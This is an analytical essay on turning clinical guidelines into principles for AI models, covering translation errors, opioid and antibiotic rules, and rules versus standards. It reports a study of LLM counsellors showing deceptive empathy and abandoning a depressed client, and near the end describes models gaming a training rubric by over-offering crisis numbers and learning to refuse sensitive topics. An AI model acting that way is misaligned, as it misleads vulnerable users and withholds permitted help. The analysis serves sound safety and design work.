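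The panel's scores differed from the people's by 0.26 on average, while the WHO prompt improved the overall score by only 0.07. The improvement could still be real, because random errors mostly cancel out over 400 dilemmas, but a bias shared by all the judges would remain. For instance, if they all liked answers that mention many considerations, they would favour any constitution that listed more of them.

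Stronger models may also have less to gain. The largest model in the study, gpt-oss-120B, scored 1.82 on the dilemmas without a constitution and 1.84 with the best one. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 1.57 to 1.72. But the larger model was already close to the maximum of 2, so these criteria may be too easy to show what a constitution adds to it.

### Therapy prompts and professional ethics

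A model can give good single answers and still handle a conversation poorly. For *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues worked for 18 months with seven peer counsellors, who wrote system prompts based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). The counsellors tried the prompts on themselves in 110 sessions, discussed the results and revised the wording. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions, in which a model replied to clients' messages from real, published transcripts.

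The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation, which they grouped into five themes and compared with professional codes such as the APA's.

| Theme | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor adaptation to the person | The model repeatedly labelled quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking |
| Poor collaboration | It reinforced a client's belief that her father wished she had never been born |
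| Deceptive empathy | It told a bereaved client, "Oh, dear friend. I see you" |
| Unfair discrimination | It offered advice about independence to someone worried about their role in the family |
| Poor handling of crises | It told a lonely, depressed client that it couldn't help, and named no service |

These findings show that a prompt based on a respected therapy doesn't guarantee ethical conduct. The study didn't test unprompted models, so it can't show whether the prompts made the models' conduct better or worse. It also doesn't report how often each violation occurred, so a problem in the table could be common or rare. The prompts taught a technique rather than ethics, so a constitution based on the APA's code might have prevented some of the violations, such as abandoning the depressed client.

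The models, which included GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, are now several generations old. Newer models may handle crises much better. OpenAI's scores for sensitive conversations rose sharply after it worked with clinicians in 2025, but OpenAI did not compare that training with training on general principles.

The first problem in the table is the psychologists' complaint that the model applied standard CBT exercises whether or not they suited the client. A more capable model might not fix this, because it could follow the same prompt more closely and be just as rigid. To prevent this, the prompt would have to state when an exercise is suitable, as NICE does when it limits a recommendation to certain people.

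One of Lyu and colleagues' specific principles is to use "empathetic, non-judgmental language", which a model could satisfy by writing "I understand how you feel". One psychologist in Iftikhar and colleagues' study considered such phrases deceptive because software has no feelings to draw on. Another wanted the model to show empathy and compassion when it gave a crisis number. A more precise principle, to respond warmly to what the person has described without claiming to share the feeling, could satisfy both psychologists. The model could then say "That sounds very painful" but not "I know how that feels".

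## What is lost or distorted when guidance becomes rules?

A principle can be specific and still differ in meaning from the guideline recommendation it was derived from. This difference is called a translation error, and the faulty principle often reads as well as an accurate one.

The table below sorts these errors into seven kinds. Some of its source sentences come from NICE's self-harm guideline, and others from work on guidelines in general medicine. *The Guideline Language and Format Instrument (GLAFI)* (Gupta and Kastner, 2021) gives committees a checklist with faulty and improved recommendations side by side. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) gives its committees similar advice in *Developing clinical recommendations for clinical practice guidelines*. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) reviews guidelines for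 nine common chronic diseases.

Two of the faulty rules, on professional help and crisis resources, come from Lyu and colleagues. The source passages behind them are unknown, so the ones shown are guesses. The other faulty rules and all the repairs are invented.

| Error | Source | Faulty rule | Repaired rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength flattened | NICE: "consider" dialectical behaviour therapy for young people who have significant difficulty regulating emotion and often self-harm | Always recommend dialectical behaviour therapy to these young people | Mention the therapy as an option they could raise with their care team, and ask what they think of it |
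| Population or exception dropped | Gupta and Kastner: do not start inhaled steroids in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) who have few symptoms and a low risk of flare-ups | Advise people with COPD against inhaled steroids | If someone with COPD has few symptoms, is at low risk of flare-ups and does not already use an inhaled steroid, explain why a doctor may advise against starting one |
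| Caution hardened into a threshold | A diabetes guideline that Boyd and colleagues reviewed: looser control of blood sugar may suit older adults or people with a limited life expectancy | Tell anyone over 75 to aim for looser control | If an older person asks about their target, explain that looser control suits some people, and that their clinician should set the target |
| Addressee changed | Advice to patients: get professional help for a serious mental health problem | Use professional help for serious mental health concerns | If the user describes a serious mental health problem, encourage them to see a professional and help them work out whom to contact |
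| Local fact made universal | People in the United States can contact the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline | Include relevant crisis resources (988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline) | When someone may be in crisis, name a service in their country. If you don't know the country, ask, but first tell anyone in immediate danger to call their local emergency number |
| Reason removed | Gupta and Kastner: people with type 2 diabetes whose drugs do not cause low blood sugar should test it once or twice a week. A note explains that the committee chose this frequency by consensus because the evidence was insufficient | Tell these people to test once or twice a week | Suggest once or twice a week, but explain that this is expert opinion and that their clinic may reasonably advise something else |
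| Precondition assumed | AAP: if an infant is diagnosed with a certain illness, pediatricians should prescribe a certain drug | If a parent says their infant has the illness, recommend the drug | Explain that a clinician has to examine the child first. If one has already prescribed the drug, help the parent follow the prescription |

The COPD rule omits two limits in its source, which covers only people at low risk and only the decision to start an inhaled steroid. Someone with frequent flare-ups who already uses one could take the model's advice as a reason to stop. The rule about people over 75 wrongly relaxes the target for a fit 76-year-old and wrongly keeps a 70-year-old with a terminal illness on a strict one. Developers like thresholds because they are easy to test, and American insurers and legislators liked the doses in an opioid guideline for much the same reason.

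Following good style advice can change whom a guideline addresses. NICE's *Writing recommendations* tells committees to start with a verb if possible, and Gupta and Kastner prefer "Perform a 12-lead ECG" to a passive version. Doctors know that such a sentence is meant for them, but in a system prompt it becomes an instruction to the model. A model that took "use professional help" literally while critiquing its own answers might prefer an answer that claimed "I've checked this with a therapist".

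The word "relevant" partly fixes the principle about crisis resources, since a capable model could work out that an American crisis line is not relevant in England. But a small model trained on examples full of 988, the American number, will probably just repeat it. Canada also uses 988 for its own crisis line, so a developer who tested the model only in North America might never notice the problem.

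### Vagueness and ambiguity

Some errors begin with an unclear sentence in the source guideline. In *A Model of Ambiguity and Vagueness in Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*, Codish and Shiffman (2005) argue that clinicians interpret unclear recommendations in different ways, which causes medical errors and unjustified variation in care. They distinguish ambiguity from vagueness and consider it essential to resolve both before a computer can apply a guideline.

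AAP calls a recommendation ambiguous when it has more than one distinct meaning, and vague when it lacks a clear threshold or enough detail. "Give a crisis number if the user mentions suicide or self-harm and asks for help" is ambiguous. Someone who mentions suicide without asking for help gets the number if "asks for help" applies only to self-harm, but not if it applies to both. According to AAP, true ambiguity is uncommon and usually comes from mixing "and" with "or", or from abbreviations with several meanings. In mental health, for instance, BPD can stand for borderline personality disorder or bipolar disorder.

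Vagueness is more common. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics*, a study of official drug information, counted a warning as clear only if practically all prescribers would agree on whether it applied to a given patient. Its three signs of an unclear warning have close equivalents in mental health:

| Problem | Drug information | Possible wording in a constitution |
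|---|---|---|
| The term covers too many conditions | "Liver disease" | "Mental illness" |
| There is no cut-off or definition | "Impaired renal function" | "Severe distress" |
| The reader has to make a complex judgment | A condition "considered a significant risk factor for major bleeding" | "When clinically appropriate" |

A developer can usually repair an ambiguous sentence by finding out which meaning the committee intended. A vague sentence is harder to repair because the committee may never have decided where the limit lies. AAP says committees are sometimes vague on purpose because they lack evidence, cannot agree, fear setting a legal standard of care, or have economic reasons. Gupta and Kastner ask committees to admit when they have done this and explain why. They also show how to be more precise, replacing "periodic" blood sugar tests with tests with each meal and at bedtime for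 three consecutive days. A developer who makes that kind of change without the committee's authority has written a new clinical recommendation.

Precise wording affects behaviour. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites research in which Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67 per cent of the time and vague ones 35 per cent. The vague ones may have concerned harder decisions, but the review also cites an experiment with descriptions of patients with back pain, in which specific guidelines increased appropriate test orders and reduced inappropriate ones. If models respond to clarity as doctors do, they will follow a precise threshold more reliably than vague guidance, even if the developer invented the threshold.

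### How readers interpret "must", "should" and "may"

Readers disagree about how binding most verbs in recommendations are. In one survey, researchers showed 12 such words and phrases to people who had registered for the 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Respondents used a slider to rate how much obligation they thought guideline writers intended, from 0 (none) to 100 (full). Of the 1,332 people invited, 445 replied, and more than half of those had experience developing guidelines.

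"Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers lay within 5 points of one another. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The other terms fell in between, with wide and overlapping ranges. Because so many people did not reply, the exact medians matter less than this pattern. A developer who writes "should" cannot assume that two reviewers will consider it equally binding.

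Guideline developers in a German-speaking sample of 136 similarly rated "must" and "must not" as highly binding, but rated weaker terms less consistently. Two of five negative wordings also seemed more binding to them than their positive counterparts. Changing the positive "suggest that the user talk to a friend" to the negative "do not let the user cope alone" may therefore make the advice stronger.

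The same word can mark different levels in different guidelines. *Flying blind?*, which compares recommendations for monitoring chronic diseases, translates the top level of a German three-level scale as "should", above "ought to" and "may be considered". It describes "should" as the middle level of NICE's scale, below "must". A developer who kept the word from both would give equal weight to recommendations of different strength. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations* concludes that wording in the association's guidelines does not signal strength, so a developer would have to copy each recommendation's official grade.

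Even if everyone agreed on the scale, a weaker verb would not be enough to convey a weak recommendation. Under the *World Allergy Organization-McMaster University Guidelines for Allergic Disease Prevention (GLAD-P)*, a clinician who applies a weak recommendation has to help each patient reach a decision that fits their values. A model would therefore have to ask what the person wants, which is different from recommending something less forcefully.

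It also gives a judge model something to check. AAP warns committees about "consider" because nobody can measure whether a clinician considered an action, only whether they performed it. The same problem arises when a judge model applies "consider suggesting dialectical behaviour therapy". If it looks only for a mention of the therapy, training will reward the model for mentioning it every time, which turns "consider" into "always". The repaired rule in the table avoids this by telling the model to ask what the young person thinks.

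Another approach is to describe the people the advice suits best. *Evidence-informed language*, a survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, suggests this because wording alone did not solve the problem, and some phrases were associated with intentions to treat too many or too few patients. A principle could describe a teenager who has sudden, intense swings of emotion and often self-harms during them, which is more informative than any choice between "consider" and "may".

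### Correct rules that fail together

A set of accurate rules can still produce bad advice. Boyd and colleagues showed this by imagining a 79-year-old woman with high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes, osteoarthritis, osteoporosis and COPD, all of moderate severity. They combined the recommendations for her five diseases, choosing generic drugs and the simplest schedule they could. This was the result:

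| Time | Medicines |
|---|---|
| 7 am | Ipratropium inhaler, and alendronate once a week |
| 8 am | Calcium with vitamin D, hydrochlorothiazide, lisinopril, glyburide, aspirin, metformin, naproxen, omeprazole |
| 1 pm | Ipratropium inhaler, calcium with vitamin D |
| 7 pm | Ipratropium inhaler, metformin, calcium with vitamin D, lovastatin, naproxen |
| 11 pm | Ipratropium inhaler |
| As needed | Albuterol inhaler |

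She would take 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, not counting the weekly alendronate, which would cost $406.45 a month without drug insurance. She would also have 14 non-drug activities to keep up, even though Boyd and colleagues counted all the dietary advice as one activity.

Some of the treatments work against each other. Naproxen for her joints can raise her blood pressure and make hydrochlorothiazide, which is meant to lower it, less effective. Taking naproxen with aspirin also increases the risk of bleeding. The osteoporosis guideline recommends weight-bearing exercise, while the diabetes guideline warns that some people with advanced nerve damage should avoid it. None of the nine guidelines in the review discussed the burden of the whole treatment plan. The patient is hypothetical and the guidelines are more than twenty years old, but a committee that writes about one disease at a time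 can still miss such problems.

Principles for a model can conflict in the same way. Suppose the model should not keep giving reassurance under a principle for health anxiety, but should find out how serious an injury is under a principle for self-harm. Someone with health anxiety who has cut themselves asks for the fifth time tonight whether the wound is infected. Under the first principle, the model should not answer again, but under the second, it must check. A combined principle could have the model ask whether the wound has changed, respond to any new signs of infection, and otherwise talk about the worry without repeating the reassurance.

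Rules can also pile up without contradicting one another, as the woman's medicines do. A constitution might require an expression of empathy, a notice about confidentiality, a question about the injury, a self-care suggestion, a recommendation to see a professional and a crisis number. An answer with all six would satisfy every principle, but the person who is ashamed and doesn't want another phone number would have to read through all of it to find a sentence about what they had said.

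Gupta and Kastner ask committees to check that overlapping recommendations are consistent, but only within one guideline. The conflicts over naproxen and exercise arose between guidelines from different organisations. A developer who combines several sources may be the first to put those recommendations together, and can't rely on any committee to have checked the combination.

### How often extraction goes wrong

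Boyd and colleagues' review also shows that even doctors find it hard to extract information from a guideline. Two doctors separately made 117 decisions for the review about what the nine guidelines contained, such as whether each one addressed older people with several diseases. They disagreed on 22 (19 per cent), mostly because a statement seemed ambiguous, and settled every case by discussion.

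When Kyrychenko and colleagues had a language model rewrite short items, about 12 per cent needed correction. At that rate, a model would get about 12 of the 102 recommendations in NICE's self-harm guideline wrong. The actual number could be higher because clinical recommendations are harder to rewrite, or lower because models have improved since.

These two figures measure different things, and neither is an error rate for a current model working from a clinical guideline. To measure that, clinicians would have to mark every population, exception, recommendation strength and reason in the guideline and count how many the model lost or changed. They would also need to report each kind of error separately, because a model that kept 99 per cent of the details but lost the exception for overdoses would score well overall and still produce a dangerous constitution.

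### Errors already in the guideline

Even a rule that matches its source exactly keeps the source's faults, such as a firm recommendation based on weak evidence. *Flying blind?* found no direct evidence for some monitoring recommendations in NICE's guidelines and the German ones, yet many of these recommendations in both sets used the word "should". The committees may have had good reasons, but a model that has only the rule may present the advice as settled fact.

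The evidence behind a guideline can also come from patients unlike those it is applied to. Among the guidelines Boyd and colleagues reviewed, the one on heart failure acknowledged that large trials had not included older people. The one on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, noted that trial patients were younger than average and that the trials had excluded anyone at high risk of bleeding. If a developer copies the recommendations without these caveats, the model will give a frail 85-year-old the same advice as a younger patient.

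Committees can also disagree because their values differ. AAP points out that the American College of Radiology and the American Cancer Society reviewed the same evidence on breast cancer screening as the US Preventive Services Task Force, but gave conflicting advice. The groups weighed the benefits and harms differently. A developer who chooses one organisation's guideline therefore adopts its values too, perhaps without knowing that respected experts disagree.

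Advice also goes out of date. Boyd and colleagues left cyclooxygenase inhibitors, a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers, out of the woman's treatment because of recent evidence about their safety, although the guidelines still discussed them. A developer who followed those guidelines in 2005 could have written a rule that careful doctors were already ignoring. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed principles may become outdated when guidelines change.

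### Which errors a reader can catch

Someone who has only the constitution can still catch several of these errors, such as an instruction that a model cannot carry out, a phone number with no country given, a confusing mixture of "and" and "or", or two rules that conflict. A clinician would probably also object to a rule that recommended a drug for a child nobody had examined.

The other errors are harder to see because the faulty rule looks complete. Nothing in "Advise people with COPD against inhaled steroids" suggests that two limits are missing, and "over 75" looks like a number a committee chose. To catch a dropped exception, an invented threshold or a change of strength, the reader has to compare the rule with the source sentence. If the reason is missing, they may also need the guideline's rationale. Checking the rule against the guideline won't reveal an error inherited from the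 guideline itself, so the reader would have to consult the evidence review and look for newer guidance.

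## What happened when medicine turned its own guidelines into fixed rules?

Insurers, hospitals and legislatures were turning medical guidelines into fixed rules long before anyone wrote a constitution for an AI model. Researchers have studied the results of three American cases. A limit on opioid doses and a deadline for antibiotics both went wrong, while a short checklist for inserting catheters coincided with a large fall in infections.

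### How "carefully justify" became a limit

*CDC Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Chronic Pain* (Dowell, Haegerich and Chou, 2016) contains 12 recommendations from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. They are for primary care clinicians treating adults with chronic pain, and exclude active cancer treatment, palliative care and end-of-life care. The guideline gives opioid doses in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the amount of morphine that would have a similar effect.

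Under the fifth recommendation, clinicians should carefully reassess benefits and risks before raising a dose to 50 MME a day, and should avoid raising it to 90 or "carefully justify" doing so. The CDC put this in its stronger category, for actions that most patients should receive, but rated the evidence as type 3 out of 4, meaning that the true effect might differ substantially from the estimate. It called all 12 recommendations voluntary.

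There was no evidence that 90 MME is the point where opioids become dangerous. The CDC's experts agreed that they could not identify a single safe threshold. Compared with doses below 20 MME, the risk of overdose was 1.9 to 4.6 times as high at 50 to 100 MME, and 2.0 to 8.9 times as high above 100 MME. Among Veterans Health Administration patients who died of an opioid overdose, the median dose was 60 MME, well below 90.

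For people already taking 90 MME or more, the advice to clinicians was instead to explain the risk without judging them, offer to help them reduce the dose, and go slowly if they agreed. After years on opioids, a patient might need to reduce the dose by only 10 per cent a month, with pauses.

Much of this disappeared as other organisations adopted the guideline.

| The 2016 guideline | What it became | What was lost |
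|---|---|---|
| Avoid raising a dose to 90 MME, or carefully justify it | Daily limits, sometimes applied to people already above them | The option to justify, and the difference between raising a dose and continuing one |
| Reassess carefully before reaching 50 MME | Daily limits of 45 or 50 MME at some insurers | The reassessment |
| For acute pain, more than seven days of opioids "will rarely be needed" | State laws that cap a first prescription at seven days | "Rarely" |
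| Adults with chronic pain, outside cancer treatment and end-of-life care | Limits for some people with cancer, sickle cell crises or pain after surgery | The population |

*Commercial and public payer opioid analgesic prescribing policies* compared eight insurers. One public insurer set a limit of 45 MME a day in the month the CDC's guideline came out, so it may have planned the limit before then. Three commercial insurers set limits of 50 for some or all opioids between 2016 and 2018, and the other four had limits of 90 or higher. The study describes federal guidelines as recommending a daily limit of 50 MME, but in the CDC's guideline 50 is a point for reassessing the patient.

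State legislatures mostly limited the length of opioid prescriptions. *Changes in Postpartum Opioid Prescribing After Implementation of State Opioid Prescribing Limits* counts 36 states that introduced limits for adults between July 2016 and January 2019, usually a seven-day supply. Human Rights Watch (2018) reported that some states and Medicaid programmes (public insurance for people on low incomes) had also imposed strict maximum doses. According to Analysis Group (2024), a consultancy, Arizona's 2018 opioid law summarised the federal advice as "extreme caution in prescribing above 90 MME/day". That sounds like advice not to prescribe such doses at all, whereas a doctor can satisfy the federal wording, "carefully justify", by giving a good reason. Analysis Group also found that state and federal authorities had treated 90 MME as a warning sign in enforcement actions against pharmacies.

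Doctors could therefore get into trouble for a prescription that the guideline allowed. Human Rights Watch (2019) described physicians who reduced doses against patients' will because they feared liability or scrutiny from law enforcement. *Opioids and Chronic Pain*, a review of the evidence, suggests that the guideline had its greatest effect by convincing health care organisations that they could be liable for their doctors' violations. The review calls this an impression because it found no systematic study of the question.

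People also misread opioid guidance when nobody was enforcing it. *Perceptions and Impact of the 2017 Canadian Guideline for Opioid Therapy* surveyed physicians in Canada and found that only half were confident the guideline did not require them to reduce high doses in steps. Researchers made similar mistakes. *Response to “understanding the behavioural determinants of opioid prescribing among family physicians”* corrects a published paper that did not identify the advice to stay below 50 mg as a weak recommendation and applied the 90 mg limit to everyone, when the guideline meant it only for people starting opioids.

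### The protest and the revision

In April 2019, the guideline's three authors objected to misuses of it in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *No Shortcuts to Safer Opioid Prescribing* points out that the sentence about 90 MME does not cover stopping opioids that a patient already takes, yet others had used it to justify abruptly ending prescriptions or insurance coverage. Some had also applied the dose thresholds to medicines that treat opioid addiction. The paper warns that some clinicians may find it easier to dismiss patients on high doses than to help them taper.

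Two weeks earlier, the FDA (2019), the US medicines regulator, had warned about reports of serious harm in patients whose opioids were suddenly stopped or rapidly reduced. The harms included withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain, psychological distress and suicide. The FDA required new prescribing information, which suggests reducing the dose by no more than 10 to 25 per cent every two to four weeks but notes that no standard schedule suits everyone. The warning does not mention the CDC guideline, and such reports cannot show how many of the patients had faced a dose limit.

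In *CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids for Pain* (2022), Dowell, Ragan and colleagues state that misapplication of the agency's 2016 guideline had contributed to untreated pain, withdrawal, overdose and suicidal behaviour. They also note that opioid prescribing, including at high doses, fell faster after 2016, and that some of the policies based on the guideline may have helped some patients.

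The revision generally moves specific doses and durations from the recommendation statements to the notes that follow. The statements now set out principles, such as not raising a dose beyond the point where extra benefit is likely to shrink relative to risk. This makes it harder for an insurer to copy a single number from a statement. About 5,500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Some feared that less specific advice would leave clinicians without practical help, while others feared that numbers would end up in rigid laws again.

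### What the tapering studies can show

The largest early study of harm from tapering is *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021). It used the records of 113,618 American patients on stable, long-term, high doses of opioids. The researchers counted a patient as tapered if the average daily dose fell by at least 15 per cent within a seven-month period, then looked for later visits to an emergency department or hospital.

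| Outcome, per 100 person-years | After tapering | Before or without tapering |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose or withdrawal | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Mental health crisis | 7.6 | 3.3 |

If 1,000 people in each group were followed for a year, the tapered group would have about 38 more overdose or withdrawal events and 43 more mental health crises. Part of the first difference is unsurprising because the outcome described in AAFP's *What are the risks of tapering chronic opioids?* includes withdrawal, which a lower dose can cause directly. Faster tapering was also associated with more harm. According to the abstract reproduced by Physician's Weekly, the rate of mental health crises was 18 per cent higher for each 10 per cent increase in the fastest monthly dose reduction.

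These figures do not prove that tapering caused the crises, because doctors did not choose patients for tapering at random. A doctor might reduce the dose of a patient who has become depressed, has started drinking or is running out of pills early, and that patient may already be heading for a crisis. Agnoli and colleagues adjusted for differences in the records, but a doctor's private worry often isn't recorded. A randomised trial would deal with this problem, though few patients would let chance decide whether they lost part of their pain relief.

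The study also did not test the dose limits. Its data run from 2008 to 2019, so many of the tapers happened before the guideline existed. Some patients had presumably asked to taper.

Later studies disagree, and the guideline's distinctions seem to matter to their results. *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering* (Fenton, Magnan and colleagues, 2022), by Agnoli's team, found raised risks up to two years after tapering began. *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, covering 415,123 episodes of stable treatment, found a small absolute increase in overdose or suicide with tapering, but no significant difference for abrupt discontinuation. A Canadian study, *Discontinuation and tapering of prescribed opioids and risk of overdose*, found no link between tapering and overdose in people without an opioid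 use disorder. About 70 per cent of its patients took less than 50 MME, whereas everyone in Agnoli and colleagues' study took at least that much. In *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose*, patients who had recently reached high doses had fewer overdoses if they began tapering within three months.

Tapering may therefore be fairly safe for someone who has just reached a high dose and risky for someone who has depended on one for years. The 2016 guideline gave these patients different advice, but a flat limit applies equally to both.

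### Antibiotics within four hours

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, measured how often American hospitals gave pneumonia patients their first antibiotic within a set time of arrival. Each hospital's results became public. In 2004 the time limit fell from eight hours to four.

The evidence came mainly from hospital records. In a study of more than 13,000 Medicare patients, Houck and colleagues (2004) found that 6.8 per cent of those treated within four hours died in hospital, compared with 7.4 per cent of those treated later. A difference this small could easily reflect other differences between the patients. Confounding can also make early treatment look harmful. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia*, a study of 7,569 intensive care patients, found that 26.1 per cent of those treated within three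 hours died, compared with 21.5 per cent of those treated later. The most likely explanation is that doctors treated the sickest patients first, but the records contained no measure of severity that could confirm this.

A four-hour deadline also makes sense only if doctors know who has pneumonia. One study, reported by HealthDay, found that 19 patients (22 per cent) had unusual symptoms or test results that could justify waiting. If doctors had waited past four hours for all of them, the hospital could have treated at most 78 per cent of patients on time. Yet one hospital association had set a goal of 90 per cent for all such measures, according to HCPLive. To be sure of meeting the deadline, doctors had to give antibiotics to people who might have pneumonia before finding out whether they did.

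Kanwar, Brar and colleagues compared patients admitted in 2003, before the four-hour deadline, with others admitted in 2005. MDedge reported the results they presented at a conference:

| | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Received antibiotics within four hours | 54% | 66% |
| Final diagnosis was pneumonia | about 76% | 59% |

In *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, Kanwar and colleagues reported that for every 100 patients admitted with suspected pneumonia, 12 more received antibiotics on time, but 17 more turned out not to have pneumonia. They found no significant difference in deaths, and warned that linking the antibiotic deadline to payment could lead to more misdiagnosis and unnecessary antibiotics.

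*Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia* (Welker, Huston and McCue, 2008) compared 255 patients before the same change at a community hospital with 293 after it. O'Reilly (2008) summarised the result as a 39 per cent higher likelihood of misdiagnosis. Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out other causes, such as a different mix of patients, but two studies found the same problem, and the deadline gave doctors an obvious reason to diagnose pneumonia too readily. Some misdiagnosis would happen without any deadline. A much later study of 48 Michigan hospitals, *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults*, found that 12 per cent of treated patients did not meet its criteria for pneumonia.

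The Joint Commission later extended the deadline to six hours. *Emergency Department Pneumonia Patients Who do not Meet the Six-Hour Criteria* notes that little evidence supported any specific time. The measure was eventually dropped.

### Five steps for inserting a catheter

Doctors in intensive care often put a central venous catheter, a long tube for giving drugs and fluids, into one of a patient's large veins. Bacteria can enter the blood along it. The CDC had a guideline on preventing these infections, and a team led by Peter Pronovost chose five of its recommendations that seemed both effective and easy to adopt:

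1. Wash your hands.
2. Cover the patient with a sterile drape, and wear a cap, mask, gown and gloves.
3. Clean the skin with chlorhexidine, a disinfectant.
4. Avoid the vein in the groin if possible.
5. Remove catheters that the patient no longer needs.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported results from 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months, where one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half the units then recorded no infections in a quarter.

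Besides handing out a checklist, the units kept the supplies together on a cart, discussed every day whether each patient still needed the catheter, and received regular reports of their own infection rates. Staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, including Pronovost, argue in *Explaining Michigan* (2011) that the programme also worked through pressure from other hospitals and by persuading staff that infections were a problem they could solve. On this view, copying the five sentences alone would achieve much less.

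The study had no control group, so it is also uncertain how much of the fall the programme caused. England tried a similar programme, which Bion and colleagues (2013) evaluated in *'Matching Michigan'*. Infections in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, but the decline did not speed up after staff were trained. Infections that patients had acquired before reaching intensive care fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues concluded that much of the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. Nobody has found that the five steps harmed patients in the way the other two rules appear to have.

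### Why the catheter steps were safer to fix

| | Opioid limits | Antibiotic deadline | Catheter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Keep the dose below a number | Give a drug by a set time | Prepare and insert a tube in a set way |
| Patients | Very different kinds of pain, and different histories with opioids | Often without a clear diagnosis yet | Different illnesses, but a similar need for clean skin and hands |
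| Who enforced it | Insurers, pharmacies, employers and authorities | National bodies, through published scores | Colleagues in the room |
| Exceptions | Few under some limits | A doctor who waited for a diagnosis could miss the deadline | Emergencies, and the groin vein when necessary |

Almost every patient benefits when doctors wash their hands, even before a diagnosis. But the right opioid dose depends on the person, and whether to give antibiotics depends on a diagnosis. It also mattered that the people enforcing the catheter steps could see the patient, whereas an insurer's computer can detect an opioid dose of 90 MME but not whether there is a good reason for it.

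We can't tell from three cases which of these explanations is right, because the catheter steps had several advantages at once. Still, the cases suggest which clinical recommendations a developer can safely turn into fixed rules. "Tell someone who has taken an overdose to get urgent medical advice" resembles handwashing, because it is right for nearly everyone it covers and does little harm when it proves unnecessary. "Give a crisis number in the first reply" is closer to the antibiotic deadline, because the model would have to act before it is clear what is wrong.

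### When a training reward acts like a hospital score

Nobody pays or punishes a model for following its constitution, and a model has no licence to lose. When the principles are only in a system prompt, there is no equivalent of the insurer or the published score. The model's errors are then more like those of the Canadian physicians, who misread a guideline without anyone forcing them to.

Training is different, because a reward can distort behaviour much as the antibiotic measure did when it counted late treatment but not needless treatment. A rubric might give a point for offering a crisis number to a user in danger but deduct nothing for offering one to anybody else. If five users in 100 test conversations are in danger, a model that gives the number to all 100 scores five, while a model that gives it only to four of the five scores four, so training favours the first model. To correct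 this, the rubric also has to penalise giving the number to users who aren't in danger.

A model can also learn to do something like dismissing difficult patients. If its training reward penalises bad advice about opioids but not refusals, the model may learn to avoid the subject, as probably happened with sensitive subjects in Anthropic's early work.

Qualifications in the constitution won't prevent either problem if the rubric leaves them out. The 2016 guideline included "voluntary", "carefully justify" and separate advice for people on high doses, but the organisations that enforced it kept only the number. An AI developer usually writes both the constitution and the rubric, which puts it in a better position than the CDC, which could not rewrite an insurer's policy. The developer can also correct a mistake much faster than the six years between the two CDC guidelines. But until it does,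 a faulty rule affects every conversation the model has on the subject, whereas some doctors went on using their own judgment.

Suppose a developer had written "Advise users not to take more than 90 MME of opioids a day". A woman who has taken 120 MME for ten years asks whether her dose is too high. The model tells her to cut down, and she might stop that night. A version closer to the 2016 guideline would be:

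> If someone takes a high dose of opioids, explain that the risk of overdose rises with the dose. Do not tell them to stop or cut down on their own. Encourage them to ask their prescriber whether a lower dose would suit them, and explain that any reduction usually needs to be slow. If they have signs of an overdose, tell them to call emergency services at once.

The matching rubric should deduct points from an answer that gives her a target dose, even if the number comes from the CDC.

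## When should a principle be a fixed rule and when should it leave room for judgment?

"Give a crisis number whenever someone mentions self-harm" is a rule because it fixes in advance what the model does when a stated condition holds. "Help people in distress find the support they need" is a standard, which states an aim and leaves the model to work out what that requires in each conversation.

A rule is over-inclusive when it applies to cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within it. The crisis number is meant to connect people in danger with help. The rule is over-inclusive because it sends the number to a nursing student writing an essay about self-harm, who doesn't need it. It is also under-inclusive, because a man who has given away his dog and written goodbye letters to his friends gets nothing if he never mentions self-harm. Widening the trigger to "any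 sign of distress" would probably catch him, but it would also send the number to people who have only had a bad day. The standard as written has neither fault, though a model can make both kinds of mistake when applying it.

### What rules and standards cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, compares the costs of rules and standards. With a rule such as a speed limit, legislators work out in advance what safe driving requires. With a standard such as "drive with reasonable care", each driver has to work it out on the road, and a court has to do so again after an accident. Rules therefore usually cost more to write but less to follow and enforce. People are also more likely to do what the law intends when it costs them less to find out what a rule requires.

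A developer only has to write a rule once, so the work is more worthwhile the more often the situation comes up. It makes sense for clinicians to spend a week agreeing on what a model should say after an overdose, but less sense to spend a week on how it should answer someone with health anxiety who asks for the fifth time whether a cut is infected.

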